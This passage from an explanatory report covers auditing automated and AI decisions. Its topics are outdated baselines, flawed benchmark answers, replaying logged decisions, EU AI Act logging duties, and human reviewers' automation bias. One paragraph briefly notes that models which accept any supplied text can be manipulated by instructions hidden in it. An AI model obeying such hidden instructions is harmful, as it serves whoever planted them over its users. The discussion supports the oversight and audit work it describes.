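The dates of the reference and the judge's training also matter, because the judge's knowledge may be more outdated than the reference. The judge's objection to the reference deserves more weight if the reference is older than the judge's training data, or if the judge can cite a dated source. For a shop's refund limit, the judge's memory should carry no weight against the policy text.

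Sun and colleagues warn that a model forced to accept whatever text it receives would be easier to manipulate through instructions hidden in that text. They also found the opposite failure in a newer model, GPT-5.2. When they told it to answer from its own knowledge, it was right 89.2% of the time if the accompanying passage agreed with that knowledge, but only 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted it. A judge told to assess the truth independently might therefore still follow a wrong reference because it has seen it.

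### Disagreements in which neither side is wrong

Some questions have more than one defensible answer. In RuleArena Airline, a passenger receives a more generous weight allowance for some bags, but the task does not specify which ones. In one case, the trip costs $1,019 if the allowance goes to one pair of bags and $949 if it goes to another. The reference answer is the cheaper total, although nothing in the question requires the lowest cost. A system that answers $1,019 may have applied every fee correctly.

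Missing information causes similar disagreements in medicine. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns the trial's requirements into separate conditions, such as a minimum age or a diagnosis.
2. It searches the patient's record for each condition and marks the value as observed, filled in under a stated policy for missing data, or unresolved.
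3. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together, decides whether the patient is eligible.
4. The solver lists the assumptions behind the decision and finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse it.

One patient was a ten-year-old boy with symptoms of sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing during sleep. The trial required no change in any medication that might affect sleepiness, and his record did not mention medication. VERDICT treated this requirement as met and listed medication as something to confirm at his first visit. Another system, TrialGPT, output that there was not enough information. Both responses are defensible, and the choice between them depends on how the trial's staff want to treat gaps in a record.

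The researchers tested VERDICT on 363 pairs of patients and trials from TREC 2021, a public benchmark with official human judgements. With GPT-5-mini as its language model, VERDICT disagreed with the reference in 59 cases (16.3%), and the researchers traced the cause of each disagreement.

| Cause of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| VERDICT filled in missing information differently from the reference | 31 |
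| The reference measured relevance more broadly than strict eligibility | 14 |
| VERDICT misread a requirement | 10 |
| VERDICT enforced a requirement that no patient record could settle | 3 |
| The trial description lacked its inclusion criteria | 1 |

The first two categories, with 45 cases, are mainly differences in the standard applied, and none of the categories consists of plain errors in the reference answers. The benchmark does not specify how to treat missing information, and its judgements come from a task about finding relevant trials, not enrolling patients. If all 45 cases count as legitimate differences, VERDICT's error rate falls to 3.9%. But VERDICT's developers sorted the cases themselves, and an independent doctor might consider some of the 31 cases bad guesses. The true error rate is probably between 3.9% and 16.3%.

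For another 552 pairs, the researchers had to create the reference answers, because the original judgements concerned whether a doctor might refer the patient. They used a panel of five GPT-5 judges and had a clinician check a sample. Five judges built on the same model are likely to share many errors, so the panel adds less than its size suggests. If each judge errs in 10% of cases, the majority is wrong in about 0.9% of cases when the errors are independent, but in 10% when all five err in the same cases.

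A written policy for missing information would remove many of the disagreements if everyone followed it, but the models that decided in ordinary language often didn't. Even when the researchers had already applied the policy to each missing value, these models reached the required decision in only 71% to 81% of cases.

### A second reading in two stages

Someone still has to decide whether a disagreement comes from the system, the reference or the standard. It is safer if that person first judges the case without seeing the reference answer. Xiao and Cai found evidence for this in OpenExempt, which gives models some of its reference amounts as solved steps. In one case, a supplied step capped a rule's protection at $4,450 of a car's value, but the final reference answer protected all $8,200 under the same rule.

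The researchers gave three models 69 amended versions of these cases. When given no amounts, each model answered all 69 correctly. When given the original amounts, Haiku 5.5 answered 50 correctly, GPT6 Luna 66 and Gemma 65. Each model answered each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain Haiku's 19 failures. People also tend to defer to an answer they have already seen.

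A second reading could therefore follow these steps:

1. A reader receives the policy, the facts and the date of the decision, but neither the reference answer nor the system's response. The reader writes down an answer, the passage that supports it and any assumptions.
2. If this answer differs from the reference, the reader sees the reference and the reasons for it, and then either changes the answer or explains why not.
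3. The evaluator records the result as a reference error, a reader's error, a legitimate difference or a question that the material cannot settle.

Xiao and Cai did something similar to the first step with 24 questions from ConditionalQA, a benchmark about government guidance. Three language models read the full guidance without seeing the reference answers or one another's responses. The researchers used the disagreements to guide their own review and did not accept agreement among the models as proof. In their wider review of the benchmark, they also rejected one proposed correction as a false alarm.

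The second step requires the reasons because a correct reference answer can come from a wrong calculation. In a tax case from DeonticBench, another of the audited benchmarks, Alice may claim $2,000 for herself and $2,000 for her father, Bob. The reference program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out. The total is still $4,000, so a reader who checks only the total will approve a program that fails for a taxpayer without a dependant.

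The reasons a language model gives for its decisions are also worth checking. The VERDICT researchers altered patients' records so that a model's stated reasons for rejecting them no longer applied, and asked it to decide again. The best of the ordinary language-model systems changed its decision in 65.0% of cases and the worst in 26.6%. These figures are approximate because a clinician found only about 80% of the sampled alterations valid. Still, a stated reason often did not determine the decision.

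As when software replaces people, the evaluator should also sample cases where the system and the reference agree. In the example with 10% outdated references, the frozen system agrees with every outdated one, so a review of only its disagreements would find none of them. The current system would disagree with all of them, so comparing several systems with different training dates also helps.

Corrections must also apply to every system. If an evaluator rechecks only the answers that a favoured system got wrong, that system's score can only rise. Xiao and Cai avoided this by applying the tax rule to all 300 cases, and Haiku lost a point as a result.

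After correcting a reference answer or the scoring software, the evaluator can rescore the existing responses. But if the evaluator changes the question by adding a missing rule or an instruction to find the cheapest way to treat the bags, they have to collect new responses, because the old ones answered a different question.

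## Reconstructing the baseline from the record

An evaluator can rescore old responses because someone kept them, but to review a single past decision, a reviewer must also recover the baseline the system used. The reviewer then reruns the decision with that baseline and with others. This rerun, called a *replay*, can show whether an outdated baseline changed the result.

### What the record must hold

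To replay a decision, a reviewer needs:

- the case data as the system received them, before any later correction;
- the reference values, or the number of a fixed version that nobody can edit;
- the validity period and recording date of each reference value;
- the decision rule and threshold, in the version that ran;
- the version and settings of any model;
- the result, with the time of the decision and of any later action.

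For the kidney alert, the invented patient's record would fit on half a page and contain all six results with their dates, the criteria and the time. If it contained only the median of the earlier results, a reviewer could check the ratio but not whether the software had left out a result.

An AI agent's baseline can be anywhere in the text the model received. The logging tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) therefore stores the complete text the software assembled before each call to the model, along with every tool call and every change to the agent's memory. It also stores both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, because a provider can change the model behind a name.

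*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends also keeping the alternatives that the system rejected, but warns against logging so many small events that nobody can find the decision among them. Asking a model afterwards why it made a decision produces a new explanation and does not replay the decision.

A log can exist and still lack what the reviewer needs. *Quipu* (Brown, 2026) describes a database that checks every fact an AI agent tries to store against written policies and records each verdict. Brown built 64 test cases from its records and damaged the content in 56 of them. A check that looked only for the presence of a log passed all 64, while a check that looked for each necessary item, such as the policy applied and the person responsible, classified all 64 correctly. Brown designed both the record format and the damage, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other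 systems. But in any system, an auditor who confirms only that logs exist would fail to notice when their content is inadequate.

### A table with two dates

In the earlier example, a shop shortened its refund period on 1 March but uploaded the new text on 10 March. Suppose the employee who uploaded it typed 41 days instead of 14 and corrected the error on 12 March, and the shop then raised the limit to 21 days in June. Each limit applies to all requests made on or after its start date.

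| Refund limit | In force from | Recorded on |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 January | 1 January |
| 41 days (typing error) | 1 March | 10 March |
| 14 days | 1 March | 12 March |
| 21 days | 1 June | 1 June |

A query on this table needs two dates, the day the question is about (*v*) and the day someone could have asked it (*r*). The software ignores entries that start after *v* or that the system received after *r*, and returns the remaining entry with the latest start date. If two entries start on the same day, it returns the one with the later recording date.

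| Question asked in September | *v* | *r* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system hold on 5 March? | 5 March | 5 March | 30 days |
| What did it hold on 11 March about 5 March? | 5 March | 11 March | 41 days |
| What do we now know about 5 March? | 5 March | today | 14 days |
| What applies today? | today | today | 21 days |

A database that overwrites its values contains only "21 days" in September, so it returns that answer to all four questions. A reviewer using it would conclude that a 20-day-old purchase qualified for a refund on 5 March, though the shop's policy for that day never allowed this.

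The reviewer needs both the validity period and the recording date of each entry. With validity periods alone, the reviewer finds 14 days for 5 March but cannot tell when the chatbot received that limit. With recording dates alone, the reviewer can recover the 30 days but cannot distinguish the correction on 12 March from the change of policy on 1 June. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) makes the same point about agents whose knowledge changes after a decision. An old entry was right for its time if the world has since changed, but wrong from the start if somebody has corrected the record. The database in *TGMS* (2026) has separate commands for changes and corrections, and neither deletes the old entry.

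*post-graph-rag* (2026) calls the question of what the system held the auditable one, because answering it reconstructs a past answer, not a past world. Some agent memories also keep both dates, but the reviewer has to supply both. If a user leaves the recording date out of the query defined in *Composable Trust Infrastructure for Manufacturing Knowledge Graphs* (2026), it returns the current version of the record. In the shop's case, the query would return 14 days for 5 March, with no warning that the chatbot had been working with 30.

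### Three replays

Once the reviewer has the record, three replays narrow down what went wrong. Each changes only the baseline.

| Baseline in the replay | What a different result means |
|---|---|
| The one in the record | The record is faulty or the system is unstable |
| The best one available at the time | The outdated baseline mattered |
| Today's | The decision may need reopening, but this alone does not make it unreasonable |

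Suppose that on 5 March the chatbot approved a refund for a purchase made 20 days earlier, and on 20 March it refused one for a purchase made 18 days earlier. A reviewer receives both customers' files in September.

| | Request of 5 March | Request of 20 March |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision | approved (limit 30) | refused (limit 14) |
| Replay with the recorded baseline | approved (30) | refused (14) |
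| Replay with the best available baseline | refused (14) | refused (14) |
| Replay with today's baseline | approved (21) | approved (21) |

Replaying the request of 5 March with the recorded baseline gives the same approval, so the reviewer has no reason to doubt the record. Replaying it with the best available baseline gives a refusal, so the outdated limit caused the refund. Whether anyone acted unreasonably depends on who could have supplied the new limit. If the managers signed the 14-day policy on 20 February, the shop had almost two weeks to upload it, while the chatbot had only the old text. Today's baseline gives an approval again, so a reviewer who ran only that replay would have found nothing wrong.

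The refusal of 20 March was correct under the policy then in force and would be wrong only under today's baseline. The shop may want to pay the customer anyway, but it has no grounds to blame the chatbot. Reopening an old decision matters more when it still has effects, such as keeping someone on a blocklist.

The two-date table cannot supply the best available baseline on its own. It shows that the limit for 5 March was 14 days, but not whether anyone could have known this on 5 March. If the managers had decided on 8 March to backdate the change, the best available baseline would have been 30 days, and the replay would have confirmed the approval. The reviewer therefore has to check when the new limit was first set, using evidence from outside the system such as the date on the signed policy.

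The replay with the recorded baseline should come first, because the other replays are hard to interpret if it fails. Suppose an agent approves 90% of requests like this one at random, whichever limit it receives. A single replay with each of two limits would then give different results 18% of the time, and the reviewer would wrongly attribute the difference to the baseline. Twenty runs with each limit would show that the limit affects the decision if approvals fell from about 18 with one limit to about 2 with the other.

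A reproducible decision can still be a bad one, as with Robodebt's averaging. Han (2026) reports in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* that credit decisions can be perfectly reproducible even when the system can no longer tell applicants apart.

Keeping the old rule and the old software is also important when changing the baseline. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) distinguishes historical replay, which applies the policy version that governed the original request, from re-execution, which runs the current software on stored inputs. If a reviewer puts today's limit into today's software and gets a different result, either the limit or the software could be the cause. Agents are harder to test this way because, with the 14-day limit, the agent might look for an exception it didn't originally need, and the record will not contain a result for that search.

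Brown's test shows how misleading a replay under current rules can be. His simulated system made 56 decisions, with a policy change partway through. All 50 approvals were approved again when replayed under the rule and data of their own time, but all 50 were refused under the later rule. Brown planted the change to produce this contrast, so the figures do not show how often policies change in practice.

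He could not fully replay the six refusals because his database discards the data it refuses and keeps only the verdict. He could confirm which rules had applied, but not whether they justified the refusal. This is a serious gap for a reviewer, because people contest refusals more often than approvals. A system should keep the data behind both.

### A national replay of the kidney alert

Researchers recomputed the kidney alerts for much of England using their own code for the national algorithm. They ran it on 9.1 million creatinine results from 29 laboratories, covering 475,634 patients between December 2014 and September 2020. Every month, the laboratories send the UK Renal Registry their alerts and the patients' results from the previous 15 months, which is long enough to cover the one-year baseline. The laboratories had sent about 1.58 million alerts, and the researchers' code produced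 about 1.65 million.

This was a replay with the recorded baseline. If the records were complete and every laboratory ran the national rule, the two sets of alerts should match. The researchers compared them using *Gwet's AC1*, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement. It equals 1 when the two sets always agree. They counted neighbouring stages as partial agreement.

Agreement with the central code was 0.98 overall and 0.97 to 0.98 within each of the three known software suppliers. Among the 29 laboratories, it ranged from above 0.80 to 0.98 in 26 and from 0.17 to 0.23 in the other three. Two of those three used a supplier whose laboratories agreed well with the code as a group, which suggests a fault at the laboratories themselves. But the researchers knew the supplier for only 13 of the 29 laboratories.

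In the three laboratories with low agreement, many alerts were for results in which the central code found no injury. The laboratories had marked 38% to 55% of such results as stage 3 in one pattern of error and 88% to 92% as stage 1 in another. These laboratories accounted for about 8% of all alerts, so their low agreement has little effect on the national average.

Results that triggered no alert also inflate the figure of 0.98. Laboratories don't report these results, so the researchers counted every result without an alert as a decision not to alert, and these made up most of the 9.1 million results. Among the results for which a laboratory had sent an alert, agreement was 0.83.

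They did not inspect the laboratories' code, so they could only suggest causes, partly from a national survey:

- Half of the surveyed laboratories said that they could edit their code, and at least 11% used an algorithm of their own.
- Some laboratories did not run the algorithm on every creatinine result.
- Many suppressed alerts from certain departments, sometimes more widely than the guidance allows. Some may also have suppressed repeat alerts for the same patient.
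- Only 56% had a way to check that the data they sent to the registry were complete.

Incomplete data do not seem to be the main cause. The researchers left out 11 laboratories with gaps in their data, and agreement among the rest was still 0.97. The three laboratories with low agreement had also sent largely complete data.

Agreement was lower, at 0.88, for the quarter of results with the highest baselines. The laboratories marked 9% of these as stage 3, while the central code marked 4%. This gap could come from mistakenly treating every creatinine above 354 µmol/L as stage 3 without checking that it is at least 1.5 times the baseline. A reviewer with access to the code could check this in minutes.

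If the registry has no alert for a result, the laboratory's software may have found no injury, or staff may have suppressed the alert or failed to send it. A log with one line for every result the software evaluated would distinguish these cases. The researchers could consider only 37 of 187 laboratories because the others had not sent complete enough data.

### Changing one piece of evidence

Replacing one baseline with another is a special case of a more general test, in which the reviewer changes one piece of evidence, keeps the rule and everything else fixed, and sees whether the decision changes. Suppose the shop requires both a purchase within the limit and a receipt. The refund then depends on the limit only if the customer has a receipt. Without one, the shop refuses the refund whatever the limit is, so an outdated limit would not have affected the decision.

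Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, turned this idea into a large set of test cases about contracts and eligibility rules. Each case has several conditions, and the evidence can satisfy a condition, contradict it or leave it open. The rule requires either all of the conditions or any one of them. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They chose one piece of evidence and changed it in up to six ways: removing it, reversing it, replacing it with a relevant or an irrelevant fact, weakening it or strengthening it.
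2. They judged whether the condition it supports was now satisfied, contradicted or open.
3. They applied the rule to work out the new decision.
4. They called the evidence *decision-critical* if any permitted change could alter the decision.

As controls, they also reworded evidence without changing its meaning and inserted irrelevant text, neither of which should alter a decision.

The test set included 978 changes of the six kinds. Of these, 483 altered a condition, but only 227 of those also altered the decision. In the other 256 (53%), the remaining conditions kept the decision the same. This share depends on how the researchers built the cases and is not an estimate for real decisions.

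The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to recognise decision-critical evidence from the original case alone. It was right in 68.28% of 207 cases, compared with 63.77% for the best rival method and 60.07% for the same model without this training. These results are modest, since 122 of the 207 pieces of evidence were not critical and a program that always answered "not critical" would have scored 58.9%.

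In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave the system both the original and the altered case and asked whether the decision would change. Its accuracy, averaged over changed and unchanged decisions, was 90.83%. The two tests set different tasks, but a reviewer who can make the change has little reason to rely on a model's guess about its effect. One weakness was that the system reported a change more often than the best rival did when the researchers had only reworded the evidence or added irrelevant text.

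The labels came partly from language models, so three people independently checked 400 randomly chosen pairs of original and altered cases before discussing their disagreements.

| What the reviewers checked | Pairs that passed, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| The evidence belonged to the stated condition | 400 |
| The change was of the intended kind | 389 |
| The label for the condition was right | 363 |
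| The decision was right | 385 |

The condition label was wrong in 37 pairs, but the decision was wrong in only 15 of them, so the mistake did not change the outcome in the other 22. The reviewers took the labels of the original cases as given, so the audit could not detect errors in them. The researchers corrected the mistakes they found before running their experiments.

The test misses important evidence when either of two facts would be enough to support the decision. If a customer qualifies for a refund both by date and because the product is faulty, removing either fact leaves the refund in place, so neither looks critical. The reviewer has to remove both to see that they matter.

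Zhang and colleagues also measure what the rule requires after a change, which can be compared with what a particular system does in a replay. If changing the limit should reverse the decision under the rule but the chatbot gives the same answer, it probably did not use the limit.

### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires very few systems to keep a record of their reference data. *Article 12*, as reproduced on the European Commission's website, requires all high-risk AI systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. This general duty does not mention baselines, and providers could disagree about whether it includes them.

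The explicit duty applies only to remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from security footage. For these systems, the logs must include at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- "the reference database against which input data has been checked by the system";
- the input data for which the search led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

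The kidney alert, the bank's fraud filter and the refund chatbot fall outside this list. Even for face searches, the list does not include the version of the database, the dates of the pictures in it or the threshold for a match. If the police replace a photograph after the search, the name of the database and the time of the search are enough to recover the old one only if the database keeps its history. A log of this kind would not have shown the age of the photograph in the Woodruff case either, since a detective chose that picture after the search. The log also need not include the input for a search that wrongly found no match.

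The duty also does not apply until 2 December 2027, under the amending regulation of July 2026, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation cites delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that will supervise the rules. Systems on the market by that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that buys a face-search system in 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years without this log.

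### Storage, privacy and models that no longer exist

Records of simple decisions take little storage. Brown measured about 8.3 kilobytes for each batch of facts his database took in. At that rate, a shop that makes a thousand refund decisions a day would need about 3 gigabytes a year. But if an agent calls its model 20 times per decision, with 400 kilobytes of text in each call, the same shop would need nearly 3 terabytes a year. Much of that text repeats from one call to the next, so storing each document once and referring to it by version would save most of the space.

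Privacy is harder to reconcile with replay, because a record that lets a reviewer recover a patient's baseline also contains the patient's blood results. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) by default stores only a *hash* of each text sent to and from the model. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes. A reviewer can use it to confirm that a document is the original, but not to rerun the decision. Hashing also protects short values poorly. Anyone with the plain hash of a creatinine result could compute the hashes of all whole numbers up to 2,000 and find the match.

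*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) leaves the raw prompts, responses and consumer complaints out of its public files, so it does not claim that others can replay the runs exactly. An organisation can instead keep the full data under restricted access until the time for complaints has passed. If it deletes or withholds anything, the record should show this, so that a reviewer can distinguish deleted or withheld evidence from evidence the system never captured.

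Reconstructing the baseline is hardest when another company runs the model. In one of Han's credit experiments, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal and might suspect a faulty record, although neither the record nor the baseline had changed.

*NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording and replaying agent runs, can replay a run exactly only with the same model weights (the numbers learned in training), data and software environment. If any of these is missing, it does not run, rather than silently substituting something else. This is right for a reviewer's tool, but few customers of a hosted model will have the weights needed for an exact replay.

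Without the old model, a reviewer can still read the baseline from the log and apply a written rule by hand, for example by checking that 20 days is more than 14. For decisions that depended on the model's own judgment, the reviewer can run the current model many times with each baseline. This shows how much the baseline affects the current model's decisions, but the retired model may have responded differently.

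## What human reviewers notice

Reviewers usually replay a decision only after someone has begun to doubt it. Far more often, a person receives an automated result with no sign that anything is wrong and has to decide whether to act on it. Researchers can't easily study how often people catch results based on wrong reference data, because it would be unethical to deliberately give a child protection office wrong data. However, a software fault in Pennsylvania gave one such office wrong data.

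### The hotline in Allegheny County

People who suspect that a child in Allegheny County is being abused or neglected can call a hotline. A call worker then decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave its call workers a computer-generated risk score to help with this decision. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what the workers did when the score was wrong.

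The tool, called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, works as follows:

1. Software retrieves records on everyone connected with the case, including past contact with welfare services, courts and mental health services.
2. One model estimates the probability that the authorities will later place the child outside the home, and another estimates the probability of a further call about the child.
3. The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20.
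4. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the case.
5. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool flags the case as a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

Suppose a family has two children with placement scores of 12 and 15, and scores of 17 and 9 for a further call. The worker sees 17. No flag appears, because neither placement score reaches 18.

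The fault was in the first step, where some database queries returned zero when the true value was higher. A family with a long history could therefore look as if it had none. The models then ran as designed on wrong reference data.

The county disclosed the fault, and the researchers compared the scores workers had seen with scores recomputed from the records. Most pairs were the same or close. The recomputed scores are an imperfect standard because records change as a case develops. The county may later identify a different adult as the abuser, for example, so some differences come from information that nobody had at the time of the call.

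### What the workers did with wrong scores

The data ran from January 2015 to December 2017. The researchers left out cases without a score, calls that the law requires the county to investigate, and families already under investigation. That left 11,802 cases.

The workers used the tool. They sent about 45% of cases for investigation both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different cases. Among cases whose recomputed score warranted a flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

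They also departed from the tool often, and more so when it was wrong.

| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Shown score of 11 to 15, recomputed score higher | almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, recomputed score equal or lower | about 30% |
| All cases shown with a mandatory flag | 66% |
| Cases shown with a flag by mistake | 57% |

The evidence is strongest for underestimated scores. Among cases that should have had a flag, workers investigated about the same share regardless of the score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. The investigations also seem to have been justified. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services in more than half of those with an underestimated score and in 15% of the others.

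When scores were too high, by contrast, workers mostly treated the cases like correctly scored ones showing the same score, except in the highest group. Even there, they investigated more than half of the mistakenly flagged cases. One plausible reason is that an unnecessary investigation is easier to defend than a missed case of abuse. Workers also had to ask a supervisor to close a flagged case.

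### Correcting a score without noticing the fault

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers could compensate because they still had the call and the county's records, which contained the correct history. Many had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. The tool displayed a score but not its inputs. The researchers suggest that if it had displayed them, workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

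But a worker can make the right decision without noticing that the score is wrong. Suppose the tool shows a score of 12 for two cases. After reading the files, a worker would rate one at 12 and the other at 18. If she averages her rating with the tool's and investigates anything above 14, she will investigate only the second case, which averages 15. She may regard the gap between her rating and the tool's as normal and see no reason to report a fault. Averaging also corrects only part of an error. If she had rated the second case at 15, the average would have been 13.5 and she would have closed it, even though her own rating was above 14.

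The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), reanalysed the data in a second paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Using a regression on 23,626 cases, controlling for the month, the worker and the type of allegation, they found that the fault had not affected cases at random. Among cases with the same recomputed score, those whose displayed score was too low had 1.7 times the odds of being investigated. Once investigated, they had 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. These families were therefore at higher risk than even the recomputed score indicated, and the workers may have been responding to that risk.

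The ideal comparison would be with similar families from before the tool arrived, but nobody has been able to reproduce the fault, so the researchers could not tell which earlier cases it would have affected.

The second paper also weakens the finding about mistaken flags, because it counted only 41 such cases. With so few, the 57% rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so the gap between 57% and 66% could easily be chance. The regression suggests that a mistaken flag made an investigation more likely and that fewer of those investigations led to services. Neither result met the paper's threshold for statistical significance, but both are what we would expect if some workers deferred to the flag.

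An observational study of one office cannot show which of its features caused the result. The researchers could not remove some workers' access to the records, or compare experienced workers with people who had only worked with the tool. Results elsewhere may even be the opposite. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated some of the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low.

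### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a short review of the research, defines two kinds of error that result from it. Following incorrect advice is an *error of commission*, and missing a problem that the system did not flag is an *error of omission*. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to disregard useful advice after seeing the system make mistakes.

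Access to the evidence does not reliably prevent automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing both the images and an AI system's suggested ratings. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

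People are also worse at catching errors that look normal. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), participants rejected 9.5% of correct recommendations and 28.7% of incorrect ones. In the animal identification task, they rejected 28.4% of the incorrect recommendations that looked abnormal and 15.4% of those that looked normal. An outdated baseline often produces errors that look normal. A refund limit of 30 days looks as reasonable as one of 14 days, and only someone who knows the current policy will object to it.

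Catching one mistake does not make people much more careful about the next recommendation. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated a probability, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their estimate. They moved their estimates an average of 0.071 towards the recommendation in ordinary rounds and 0.036 in the round after an obvious AI mistake. Adjusting for who the participants were and what the AI had recommended reduced that difference from 0.035 to 0.007.

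Not every experiment finds automation bias. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022) had people play an oil-drilling game with computer advice, and the players relied on the advice neither too much nor too little. The game required no expertise and didn't affect anyone's health or liberty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. An organisation therefore can't assume that its reviewers catch errors at the rate found in someone else's study.

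### An experiment with emissions tables

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how people check AI suggestions in a task with known right answers. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through an online platform. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the statement was correct. A scope is a category of emissions, such as those from a company's own operations. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves so they could control the errors.

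They varied three things at random:

- half of the participants had to supply the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it;
- the first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong;
- half of the participants could earn a bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Participants were scored on the remaining seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. They handled 66% of the seven correctly if they only had to reject errors and 68% if they also had to supply the right value. Someone who rejected every suggestion without looking would have scored 57%.

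Having to supply the value made people reject fewer suggestions. They let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their accuracy did not fall. The difference between 66% and 68% disappeared in the researchers' regression models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions only that people corrected fewer errors when this took extra effort, which makes the effect sound more harmful than it was. The effect could still be harmful where a missed error is much worse than a needless correction. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them, but they did not test this.

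Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference, but participants who had expressed more favourable views of AI in an earlier survey missed more errors. More than half of the participants had not taken that survey.

For anyone reviewing baselines, the most useful result is how detection varied with the type of error.

| Error in the suggestion | Share of errors caught |
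|---|---|
| A mistyped number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A value from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| A value that broke the rules of the task | 31% |

A value from the wrong year is a simple case of an inappropriate baseline. Most participants caught it, probably because the right value was in the same table. The third kind of error is closer to Robodebt's use of annual income in a fortnightly test. Most participants missed it even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Each rate depends on only a few tables, so the choice of tables may explain part of the gap.

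The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions. Some participants who accepted a wrong value may have trusted the AI too much, while others would have made the same mistake alone. The 31% therefore describes how often people caught this kind of error, but not how much the suggestion contributed when they missed it.

### Four ways to design a review

An organisation can ask reviewers to judge a case before they see the system's output. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance, but Fogliato and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a document-assessment tool in which reviewers must complete their own assessment before they see it beside the AI's, with the differences highlighted. The developers demonstrated the tool on one research paper and did not test whether it helps reviewers catch errors.

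Judging first takes more time, since the reviewer has to do the whole task. It also fails when the reviewer and the system rely on the same outdated source. If a shop's employee and its chatbot both use the old refund policy, they will give the same wrong answer. The two-stage second reading of reference answers has the same weakness unless the reader receives the policy in force on the date of the decision.

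Hiding the outcome from reviewers is still only a proposal for limiting outcome bias and hindsight bias. The experiments on those biases did not test whether reviewers find more outdated baselines when they don't know the outcome.

Showing the baseline's date and source is also largely untested on people. *Trusting the Tool* reports experiments with information about sources, but they used a language model as the reviewer. The closest evidence from people is that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the system's output is easier than doing the task alone. A date is easy to check, because a reviewer who sees "30 days, in force from 1 January" can compare it with the current policy in seconds.

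However, explanations can make people less careful. In a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, limited explanation. A recent date might similarly reassure reviewers about a value that someone typed wrongly that morning. An organisation could check this by planting outdated baselines in some test cases and showing the date to a random half of its reviewers.

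The Allegheny study gives independent access to the records the best support from a real workplace, but access helps only if people use it. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), people with medical knowledge labelled terms in clinical text and could search for a label themselves if the software's suggestions lacked the right one. When the researchers weakened the suggestions, participants searched further only 73% of the time. They found an average of 53% of the right labels, whereas 76% of participants' labels for the same examples were right when they had normal suggestions or none. The researchers concluded that the decision to search depended partly on whether people thought the software should have found the label.

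### Cases that never reach a reviewer

All of these designs assume that somebody looks at the case. Many organisations send reviewers only the outputs that the system marks as uncertain, so the settings that define "uncertain" also limit what reviewers can notice.

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how much difference these settings can make. She had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics and compared its labels with those of human coders. She tested eight configurations, which varied such things as the examples in the instructions and whether the model reasoned before answering. Each configuration agreed with the human coders on between 68.2% and 70.3% of the questions. But when Yorke flagged outputs with a confidence score below 0.99 for review, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the eight configurations.

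Yorke's percentages imply the following numbers for two of the configurations.

| | Default configuration | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that differ from the human coding | 365 | 378 |
| Outputs flagged for review | 432 | about 11 |
| Differing labels among those flagged | 239 | about 6 |

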